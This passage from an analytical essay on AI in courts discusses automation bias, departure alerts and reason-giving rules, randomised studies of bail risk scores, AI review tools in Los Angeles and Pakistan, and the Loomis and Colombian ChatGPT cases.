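A judge who is free to reject an output may still find it hard to disregard. *AI-Assisted Judging*, a master's thesis by Sivri (2025), describes the risk of anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their final judgment towards it even if they try to correct for it. A tool that recommends sums or sentences could hide its recommendation until the judge has entered a provisional figure.

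### Departure alerts

The hardest condition to secure is that judges suffer no penalty for rejecting an output, because the penalty may be only an awkward conversation with the head of the court. Fan (樊, 2024), in *被敞视的法官*, an article on digital supervision, describes systems in Chinese courts that compare a judge's draft with a model built from similar cases and automatically warn the court's leaders if the draft departs sharply from it. Luo found that judges must then justify the departure to those leaders before going ahead.

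The leaders also influence the judge's career. Fan explains that appraisals, which rely heavily on things the court can count, help determine a judge's grade, bonus and continued place among the judges who may decide cases. A judge who thinks mainly of these rewards does best by using little discretion and meeting the formal standards. This is an argument about incentives, however, and neither Fan nor Luo counts how often judges changed a draft after a warning. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, studied two supervision platforms through official reports, which are better evidence of what courts wanted than of how judges behaved.

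This supervision predates the software. Papagianneas describes an older system in which junior judges passed difficult cases up to a presiding judge, then to a meeting of their division and sometimes to the court's adjudication committee. Fan (樊, 2025), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, writes that recent reforms have again promoted review by court leaders before a judgment goes out. Leaders could never read every draft, but with alerts they don't have to. One provincial high court told Luo that it was moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Some systems give no alert while judges keep to the standard, so judges notice the supervision only when they depart from that standard.

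The alerts address a real problem. Chinese courts wanted "similar judgments in similar cases" because laws are often vague and outside interests have tried to influence judges (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2020). Wu (吴, 2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing, covering theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Which judge heard the case explained between 5% and 11% of the differences in sentence. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, but a few departed markedly from it, some of them for several offences. Wu would have courts identify and correct these outliers and leave the other judges alone.

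Jia (贾, 2024), in *论数字法院*, also defends continuous quality checks and risk warnings, provided the judge keeps the central role. Whether that condition holds depends largely on who receives the warning and when. A judge drafting a sentence of 20 months might see on screen that similar cases usually led to between 8 and 12. If only the judge sees this, it may help the judge notice that the draft overlooks a guilty plea. If the head of the court also sees it before judgment, the head could influence an open case. The comparison is much safer once the case is over. A panel of judges could then read the files of a judge whose sentences were unusually long and find out whether that judge was harsh or had heard the most serious robberies.

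Other countries could build an alert like China's without breaking their own rules. In Brazil, for example, the CNJ's annex rates the detection of departures from decision patterns as low-risk, provided that the tool supports the court internally, helps make case law uniform and doesn't replace human assessment. The annex doesn't restrict who sees the result, but the national committee could propose that warnings in open cases go only to the judge.

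Courts need some statistics on how often judges reject a tool's recommendations. If judges reject them in half of all burglary cases but few others, the technical team should look at how the tool handles burglary. The team only needs figures broken down by tool and type of case, without the judges' names.

### Who has to give reasons?

The rule that Luo describes requires an explanation only from judges who depart from the output. Some US pretrial laws have included milder versions of this rule. Kentucky's 2011 reform, House Bill 463, required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason, though a few words were enough. In New Jersey, a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the order.

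Requiring judges to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation pushes them towards accepting it, so the effect depends on what is recommended. In Kentucky, this made it slightly harder to require money bail from a low-risk defendant. New Jersey's rule can instead discourage release when the table recommends "no release" because of a gun charge. But New Jersey also requires written reasons for every detention order, so the judge has to explain the decision either way, which removes much of the pressure to follow the recommendation.

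The pressure can be strong. Suppose a judge hears 30 bail cases in a morning and doubts the recommendation in six of them. If each explanation takes four minutes, explaining all six takes 24 minutes.

| Who must explain | Time if the judge follows all 30 | Time if the judge departs in six |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who depart | 0 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Judges who follow | 120 minutes | 96 minutes |
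| Both | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |

Acting on the doubts takes 24 minutes of a crowded morning under the first rule and saves 24 minutes under the second. Only the third rule removes the judge's reason to consider time before deciding, but it takes up two hours.

Requiring judges to explain their departures from the tool takes time and also exposes them to criticism. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a newspaper can quote the judge's explanation for departing from the tool. A judge who followed the tool can point to its recommendation and has written no explanation to quote. A court that collects reasons only for departures will also learn why judges thought the tool was wrong, but won't identify the cases in which they followed it without thinking.

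Defenders of the departure rule can reply that the recommendation may express a public policy, as Kentucky's presumption did, so a judge who sets it aside owes the public an explanation, much like a judge who declines to follow a precedent. The rule also saves work in routine cases and makes prejudice harder to hide, because a judge who keeps demanding money from low-risk Black defendants must explain each decision in writing. These arguments are good when a legislature has openly chosen the default and the judge can see how the tool reached its result. They are weaker for a language model's draft, because nobody has adopted it as policy. The comparison with precedent is also limited, because a precedent comes with reasons that the judge can answer and a risk score usually doesn't.

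Requiring reasons only from judges who follow an output would counter automation bias directly. Accepting an output is usually easiest, and under this rule the judge would have to point to something in the file that supports it. The rule could suit a new tool during its first months, or a recommendation to detain. But it also makes agreeing with a good tool more work. Some judges would reject outputs to save time, and a judge with eccentric views could ignore every recommendation without explaining any of those decisions. Consistency between judges would suffer most under this rule.

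Requiring judges to give reasons both when they follow the tool's recommendation and when they reject it treats the recommendation as one piece of material among others. A higher court can then compare how two judges handled similar defendants, including when both followed the tool, so this rule may do more for consistency than one that requires reasons only for rejections. The objection is that judges with two hours to decide 30 cases will paste the same sentence into every decision, which satisfies the rule without showing any thought.

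On balance, the third design is the best if courts keep most of the reasons short. Their length should depend on what the person stands to lose, not on whether the judge agrees with the software. For a monthly phone call, naming the fact that mattered most would be enough, which might take one minute and bring the morning's total down to 30 minutes. Judges should give full reasons for detention, whatever the tool recommended. A court that wants to learn more about its tool can ask judges afterwards about a sample of cases, including some in which they followed its recommendation and some in which they didn't.

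### May a judge refuse a better tool?

Suppose a court has tested a tool that searches case files for important documents. Out of 1,000 files, judges working alone miss an important document in 60 files and the tool does so in 30. In 20 files, both miss the same document. A judge who reads each file and then checks the tool's list will therefore miss something in only 20 files. A judge who refuses to look at the list will miss something in 60, so the refusal harms parties in 40 cases.

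It is hard to see how judicial independence could justify a judge's refusal to look at the list. Berlit argues that independence belongs to the judge's function, not to the judge personally. Parties benefit when nobody can pressure the judge, but not when the judge avoids learning about a document. Judges can't refuse to read a relevant witness statement because they prefer paper files. A judge required to look at the list would also still make every decision about the documents.

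The texts differ on this case. China's Opinions would let the judge refuse, since every user may decline help. Resolution 615 would probably allow the court to insist. The AI Act's wording, "in any particular situation", fits a decision about one file better than a permanent refusal. A judge might have a good reason to refuse in one file, for example if the documents were handwritten letters in a dialect that the court's tests never included.

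The figures also assume that judges read as carefully as before. If they relied on the list instead of reading, they would miss something in 30 files. That is still fewer than 60, but in ten of those 30 files the judge would have found the document by reading. A court can reduce this risk by running the search after the judge has read the file and made notes, then showing only the documents that the notes don't mention.

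Judges have a much stronger case for refusing a tool's output when it recommends a result. A court can check whether a document is missing from the file, but it has no correct figure to check against when deciding how much a leaking roof should reduce a builder's bill. A test could only compare the tool's figure with what other judges awarded, so "more accurate" would mean closer to the average. Predictions about defendants can be tested against what happened, though only for those whom a judge released. Even a correct estimate that a defendant has a 25% risk of missing court doesn't settle whether to detain them. A court may reasonably ask judges to consider such an estimate where the law makes it relevant, but it should not require them to start from the tool's recommended result. A judge who prefers to decide the roof case without seeing a recommendation should be free to do so.

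## How often judges depart from outputs and whether it helps

The right to reject an output protects the parties only if judges mostly reject wrong outputs. Automation bias leads judges to accept wrong outputs (over-reliance), while distrust of a tool or overconfidence in their own judgment leads them to reject correct ones (under-reliance).

Suppose a tool recommends one of two results in each of 100 cases and is right in 90. The judge corrects five of the tool's ten errors but wrongly overturns five correct recommendations. The judge has changed the result in ten cases, but the number of wrong decisions is still ten, because five of the tool's errors remain and the judge has added five more.

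The departure rate in this example is 10%. Other judges could have the same rate with very different results:

| Judge | Tool's errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Departure rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every output | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 10 |
| Judge in the example | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 10% | 10 |
| More skilled judge | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 10% | 4 |
| Less skilled judge | 2 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 10% | 16 |

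A court that knew only the departure rate could not tell the last three judges apart.

Agreement with a tool doesn't prove reliance on it, because a judge who agrees with 90 outputs might have reached the same 90 results alone. To measure reliance, a court needs to know what its judges decide without the tool. The best way to find out is to show them the output in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. To measure over-reliance, the court also needs to know which outputs were wrong.

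### Judges and risk scores

Most studies of real judges using a tool concern risk scores, either before trial or at sentencing. These studies cover simple scores, draw largely on data from before 2021, and are a poor guide to how judges use today's language models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tools have modest effects on decisions, that judges often depart from the recommendations, and that there is no sign so far of over-reliance. However, much of the older evidence is weak. They cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used a tool, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

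The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. Researchers gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases. They also knew what the tool recommended when the judge didn't see it, so they could compare agreement in the two groups:

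| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without seeing it. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, so the 75.5% rate overstates how much the judge relied on it. The judge did not become stricter or more lenient overall, since about 25% of defendants in each group received cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the agreement rate for the group with recommendations, but the trial's own table lists that rate for the group without them.

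To find out whether the recommendations helped, the researchers looked at two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have come to court anyway, and giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court. They did the same for new crimes and new violent crimes. Nobody can observe how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random selection still allows a comparison, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would miss court on a signature bond. If fewer people in one group receive a signature bond and then miss court, the judge must have identified more of the people in that group who would miss court.

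The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate on any of the three outcomes. These results are interim, and the averages could hide changes for some defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

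Following the tool in every case would have produced more errors than letting the judge decide without it, at least for missed hearings and violent crimes. It would also have led to cash bail for more people who didn't need it. This evidence suggests that the judge's freedom to depart from the tool's recommendations protected defendants, even though seeing those recommendations didn't improve the judge's decisions.

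*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a larger study of another tool, was much less favourable to judges. It covered 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges departed from 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The recommendations still had some influence, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the tool switched from recommending release to recommending detention.

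The city's rota assigned cases to judges roughly at random, which let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look less skilled just for releasing more people. When judges departed from the tool, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their departures at random. On average, departures raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

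The better judges departed from the tool's output about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the tool's factors. The difference seems to be in how judges used information the tool lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

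The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In Dane County, the researchers tested the tool's recommendations, including the cut-off, and counted unnecessary cash bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests how well the tool ranks defendants by risk. A tool can rank defendants well and still have a cut-off that is too strict, in which case a judge who departs from it may be correcting the cut-off rather than the ranking. The mid-Atlantic judges also generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges with time to question the defendant might depart more successfully.

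Judges sometimes follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia as case studies of how far a tool's effects depend on judges. Stevenson's work on Kentucky is among the studies that Angelova and colleagues cite for frequent departures. But the economist Alex Albright found a substantial effect in Kentucky by comparing bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), adding recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges have less to fear from a mistake when there is a recommendation, since they can share the blame with the tool.

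Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Judges may therefore follow a tool more often to protect themselves from criticism, even if they trust it no more than before.

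Virginia uses risk scores at sentencing, partly to identify people who could safely avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores but also departed from them in systematic ways. It detected no overall gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. A 2019 version of the paper reported shorter sentences for people with low scores and longer ones for people with high scores, which helps explain why overall imprisonment changed so little. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that simulations suggest following every recommendation to avoid prison would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges' departures helped therefore depends on how a court weighs imprisonment against reoffending.

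Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study, of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia for drug offences, fraud and larceny. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative to prison and the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose prison instead. Yi-Jen Ho, the lead researcher, concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. That may be right, but the two percentages alone do not prove it, because judges may have correctly identified riskier people and sent them to prison. Ho also found that judges disproportionately refused the recommended alternative to Black defendants, which is a serious warning about departures whatever explains the reoffending figures.

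These findings support Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view that risk scores have not taken over judges' decisions. They are weaker evidence that judges don't over-rely on the scores, because a judge who often departs from them can still follow them when they are wrong. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* gives a reason why trials may also understate the effect of everyday use.

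The 2025 paper models a judge who responds more strongly to recommendations the more often they appear. If real judges behave this way, showing a score in every case will have a larger effect than showing it in half of cases, as Dane County did.

### The Los Angeles default-judgment tool

Whether an output is wrong is easier to determine when the case file contains the answer. It often does for default judgments, which a court gives against a defendant who has not responded to the claim. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court usually has to notice any flaws itself. Each year the court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases. Its research attorneys, who review cases for the judges, spend about four minutes on each request on average and have to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

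*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 default judgments granted to companies that buy debts. In 4% of cases, major defects, such as a claim brought too late, should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. Three law students assessed each case independently, taking about 14 minutes on average, and the majority view counted as the right answer. The majority view is an imperfect standard, but the audit shows that human review without AI can miss many errors when time is short.

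To design a tool, the court's judges and research attorneys then worked with legal academics to turn the law into a detailed checklist, which they revised several times. Computer scientists on the team built software to check a file against it. The team did not treat the court's past decisions as correct answers, because time pressure might have distorted them. This was wise, since in one random sample of 92 requests the court had rejected none on the grounds the audit covered, although six had major defects.

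For each item on the checklist, the software finds the most relevant pages and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables. The software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with links to the passages. This guards against invented evidence, but the model can still miss relevant passages. Court staff and judges make the final decision.

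The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court helped design, each student reviewed 12 cases with a limit of ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students would have the tool. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and 25.9% faster. The gains varied between requirements:

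| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

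Results improved most on the first three requirements, which involve searching many pages for a particular fact. That takes much longer than checking a passage the tool has already found. Students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, though the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant. They were less accurate on the last requirement, so their changes to the tool's outputs must have introduced more errors than they corrected.

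Worledge and colleagues also measured reliance directly. They counted over-reliance when a student accepted a wrong output on a requirement that a student without the tool had judged correctly. This happened in a few cases for most requirements, but students caught most of the tool's mistakes. The benefits from accepting right outputs outweighed the harm from accepting wrong ones. This measure of over-reliance is good because it excludes mistakes that people would have made without the tool. But it compares different students, so some of the differences may come from the students rather than the tool.

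Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid claims. When students rejected a case over the last payment date, they were right 41% of the time without the tool and 57% with it. The court, by contrast, approves too many flawed claims. The tool did help students find more of the cases in which the company had asked for too much, 17 out of 18 instead of 11. Detection of the most serious defects rose from 73% to 82%, but there were only 11 such cases, so the difference was one case. The benefit in court could be larger, since the students were already much more willing than the court to reject a claim.

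The trial tested students, so it can't show how judges or experienced court attorneys would use the tool. The students were new to the task, while court staff may have reviewed hundreds of similar cases and received feedback from judges. The students also had more than twice as much time per case, and even those without the tool worked from a checklist, which court staff don't normally have. No student had to sign a judgment or face an appeal. Those with the tool used it for one session, so the trial could not show whether people check less carefully after months of mostly correct outputs.

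At the court, a research attorney may also accept a wrong output and pass it on to a judge, who sees it as the attorney's advice and may check it less closely than advice from a machine. A trial in which each reviewer works alone can't measure this. The researchers' planned year-long study at the court could follow a case from the tool to the attorney and then to the judge.

### Sitting judges with a language model

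For a field experiment in Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law. They randomly divided 1,559 sitting trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. The first received the assistant and training in using it for judicial work, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

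Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course. District courts with more specifically trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly, and measures of the quality of written judgments held steady or improved slightly. The judges did not report spending more time on legal research or administrative work.

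These results are encouraging about productivity, but they don't show how often judges accepted a wrong output. Appeals are a limited measure of accuracy because a party has to notice the mistake and have the money to challenge it. The quality measures include readability, length and an expert-validated assessment by a language model, but a judgment could score well on all of them and still leave out an important fact.

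The departure rate is also hard to define for an assistant like JudgeGPT. A judge who asks it to explain a legal concept or improve a paragraph gets no recommended result to follow or reject. The judge may accept one sentence, rewrite the next and ignore the rest. To measure reliance, researchers would need to check the assistant's statements against the law and the case file, then see which errors reached the judgment.

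Training affected which errors were likely, because judges with the specific training used the assistant more for improving text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions. A judge can compare an edited paragraph with the original in a minute, while checking an answer to a broad legal question may take an hour. Summarising is riskier than editing because a summary may leave something out.

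A judge who disagrees with a language model may be correcting an error or making one. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The question was which state's law should govern damages after a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. The judges had not seen the model's answer, so the comparison did not test whether they would rely on it.

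In this experiment, "correct" meant the answer its designers thought the law required. Some judges had to apply a flexible standard and may have used the discretion it gave them, while others may have put a just result ahead of the formal rule. Posner and Saran therefore don't assume that every departure from the law was improper. Their earlier study, *Judge AI*, raises the same difficulty, because GPT-4o followed precedent while judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant. A court that counted every disagreement with the model as a judge's error would adopt the model's approach to law without deciding to.

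### What each actor should do with this evidence

Judges have often rejected risk scores without improving on them, so courts that use scores need to find out which departures help. For language models, the little direct evidence on reliance comes from students, who accepted some wrong outputs but gained more from right ones. Courts cannot safely assume that judges will treat a fluent draft as sceptically as they have treated a score from 1 to 6. A draft supplies the wording and the argument as well as a result, and a judge who rejects it has to write a replacement.

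Court administrators should not set a target for the departure rate, because a high target would encourage judges to overturn correct outputs and a low one would encourage them to accept wrong ones. Before giving a tool to everyone, administrators should instead run a trial in which reviewers see its output in only some cases. The trial should use the court's normal time limits, since a tool that helps a reviewer with ten minutes may have a different effect on one with four. It should also include judges and court attorneys working in their usual order.

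Administrators should not use these methods to grade individual judges. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge and could show that most judges did worse than the tool, but their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify reliably which ones. Few courts will have better data. The findings are more useful for training, for example to show judges that an out-of-state address does little to predict whether someone will come back to court.

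The technical team should separately report wrong outputs that users accepted and right outputs that they rejected. For language models, it can reuse the old files from its accuracy tests to measure how many known errors and omissions users catch. It should update the checklist when judges change their reading of the law. For example, several judges in Los Angeles are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, which the software would have to reflect.

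Vendors can prevent some of these tests, so the contract should let the court keep a tested version and also let it generate an output without showing it to the judge, as the Dane County researchers did. A vendor that advertises time savings should also provide evidence of how many wrong outputs users accepted while working at that speed.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* uses two experiments on simulated legal judgments to support hiding a recommendation until the judge has a provisional view. In both experiments, people who judged the evidence before seeing wrong AI advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. When the advice was right, seeing it first gave no significant advantage in the second, larger experiment. The participants' task was much simpler than a trial, where forming a view first takes longer. A reasonable compromise is for judges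 to form their own view first on the questions that decide the case, such as whether a roof leaked, and to use the tool more freely for the rest.

Before departing from a recommendation, a judge should identify what the tool missed or got wrong and ask whether it matters to the legal question. In a bail case, a defendant's new treatment for addiction may be a good reason to depart from a score that ignores it, but a violent crime that someone else committed last week is not a good reason.

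## The duty to give reasons and to disclose AI use

The parties usually learn why a judge followed or rejected a tool's output only from the judge's reasons, which state the facts found, the law applied and the answer to the parties' main arguments. In the roof case, the homeowner can tell from the reasons whether the judge considered the photographs of the wet ceiling and gave them little weight, or never mentioned them.

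### What reasons are for

Reasons matter first to the losing party. A homeowner ordered to pay £4,000 needs to know which argument failed, and why, to decide whether an appeal is worth the fee. An appeal court needs reasons to find any mistake, and the public needs them because it can rarely control judges any other way. Writing reasons is also a check on the judge, who may discover in the process that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

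The Australian state of Victoria is typical of common-law systems in this respect. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* lists five purposes of reasons. They let the parties see how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments, and on what basis the judge decided. They also make judges accountable, help people predict how courts will decide similar cases, and help appeal courts find errors. The commission also cites *DPP v Harika*, in which Justice Gillard held that the duty to state reasons "focuses the mind on the issues".

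Judges in Victoria must also pay attention to the evidence and arguments. The commission quotes Chief Justice French in *R v Cesan*, a case about a trial judge who had fallen asleep. He held that a court's apparent inattention would ordinarily suggest to a fair observer that the court is not following the judicial process. A judge who reads only an AI summary has paid no attention to whatever the summary left out.

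Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing. It doesn't mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights has long held that a fair hearing requires them. In *García Ruiz v Spain* (1999), the court confirmed that judges need not answer every argument in detail. They must, however, answer any argument that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), the court found a violation because a Spanish appeal court had ignored a tenant's argument that his landlord sued too late.

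*Helle v Finland* (1997) is the closest of these cases to AI drafting. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that an appeal court may adopt a lower court's reasons if it has itself addressed the essential issues. By analogy, a judge could probably adopt a paragraph written by a language model, but only after personally addressing the issue.

### Three duties under one name

Rules on AI in courts often use "transparency" for three different duties:

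| Duty | What the homeowner would learn | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| To give one's own reasons | Why the leak did or didn't reduce the bill | The judge |
| To say that AI was used | That a tool summarised the file | The judge, for tools the judge used; court administration, for tools that ran earlier |
| To explain how the tool reached its output | How the tool selects documents and what it tends to miss | The technical team and the vendor |

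A judge can fully explain why the homeowner lost without mentioning AI, and a notice that AI helped with the judgment does not provide that explanation. The judge may also be unable to disclose every use of AI, for example if software sorted the claim months earlier or a clerk used a chatbot for a memo.

The third duty depends most on other people. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (Manos, Technitis and Sykiotou, 2026) points out that judges do not choose the developers of the AI systems they use, and that monitoring how well the systems work is a job for court administration. A rule that makes judges explain the algorithm therefore gives them a duty they lack the means to perform.

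How much anyone can explain depends on the tool. A defendant can recalculate the score from a points-based checklist such as the PSA by hand, but nobody can explain in the same way why a language model left out a photograph. The technical team can still say which version of the model ran, what instructions and documents it received, and how often it omits something important in tests. This information describes the tool's reliability, not the cause of a particular mistake, but it gives the homeowner a reason to ask the judge to check the file.

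In Brazil, Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires courts to use models whose operations judges and staff can understand and audit, "whenever technically possible". For high-risk tools, the court must also provide plain-language information about the results, while respecting trade secrets and preserving a minimum of transparency. If a tool is too opaque and the court can't correct this, the remedies include ending its use.

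### Loomis and the secret formula

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide what a judge may do with a risk score that nobody in the courtroom can explain. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

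The vendor, Northpointe, treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. He had also seen the same report as the judge.

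That answer is only partly convincing. A defendant who can see the inputs can correct a wrong number of arrests, but can't dispute how much each arrest counts. Giving both sides the same report treats them equally, but it left the judge as uninformed as the defendant. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The parties also disagreed about how the formula used gender.

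The Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings to the judge that the vendor has kept the weighting secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court also required warnings that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its designers had not meant it for sentencing. It wanted the warnings updated as new research appeared.

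The warnings are better than nothing, but a judge who learns from them that the tool may score some defendants too high still doesn't know by how much, or what to do with a score of eight out of ten. Local error rates would be more useful, and the state's technical staff would have to calculate them.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the warnings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway, partly because he said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody can test this. In the later Dane County trial, also in Wisconsin, seeing a tool's recommendation led the judge to agree with it in about one more case out of every 18. Written reasons would not reveal which cases those were, because a judge can list independent factors whether or not the score changed the decision.

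Two justices wrote separately about this problem. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, a distinction that is easy to define but hard to detect in a sentencing decision. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also said that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Her proposal would help judges give better reasons, but only if someone supplies trial judges with the information they need. Otherwise, each would have to study the research on COMPAS alone.

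### ChatGPT in a Colombian judgment

In January 2023, a Colombian appeal judge included several answers from ChatGPT 3.5 in the reasons for his judgment, explaining that this would save drafting time. The judgment upheld a ruling for a mother who had sued a health insurer to stop it charging fees for her autistic son's treatment and to make it pay for transport to his therapy. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case partly because it was unsure whether a judge or an AI had made the decision.

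The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) held that the judge had stated his position, identified the constitutional rules and the precedent, and resolved the case before he turned to ChatGPT, and that his judgment was therefore valid. The court still found that he had misused the tool, because he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility.

The judge had announced that he was using ChatGPT, copied out his questions and its answers, and kept the boy's personal data out of the tool. Still, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), Colombia's judicial council, explains in its guide to the ruling that quoting the exchange was only partial disclosure. Some of the answers were also imprecise, and the judge had not given ChatGPT enough context when he asked how to resolve the case. The council sent the guide to judicial staff throughout the country with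 its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

According to the court, full transparency requires judges to tell the parties that they used AI, show that they know how to use it, and describe how the system works, including its limits. They must also clearly and completely justify any reasoning that involves AI, disclose the data they used and its place in the decision, and explain why they needed the tool. This list assigns all three duties to the judge. A judge can explain why it seemed necessary to ask ChatGPT a question, but can describe how the model works only by repeating what the vendor has published.

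The court also told judges to avoid "black box" algorithms, meaning those whose inputs and results are known but whose processing isn't. Taken literally, this instruction would exclude ChatGPT, which the same ruling allows judges to use under certain conditions.

Under a more practical rule, a judge may ask a general tool descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is or where to look for case law on the health rights of autistic children, but not normative ones, such as how to resolve the case. However, a descriptive question can also bear on the outcome. The insurer had argued that the boy didn't qualify for free treatment because autism is not in itself a mental disability, so the question "What is autism?" was central to the dispute.

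The judgment's validity depended on whether the judge had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. The court inferred the order from his statement and the layout of his text. Layout is weak evidence, because a judge could consult ChatGPT first and put its answers last. A timestamped log would have been better evidence.

### A British tax judge explains what he did

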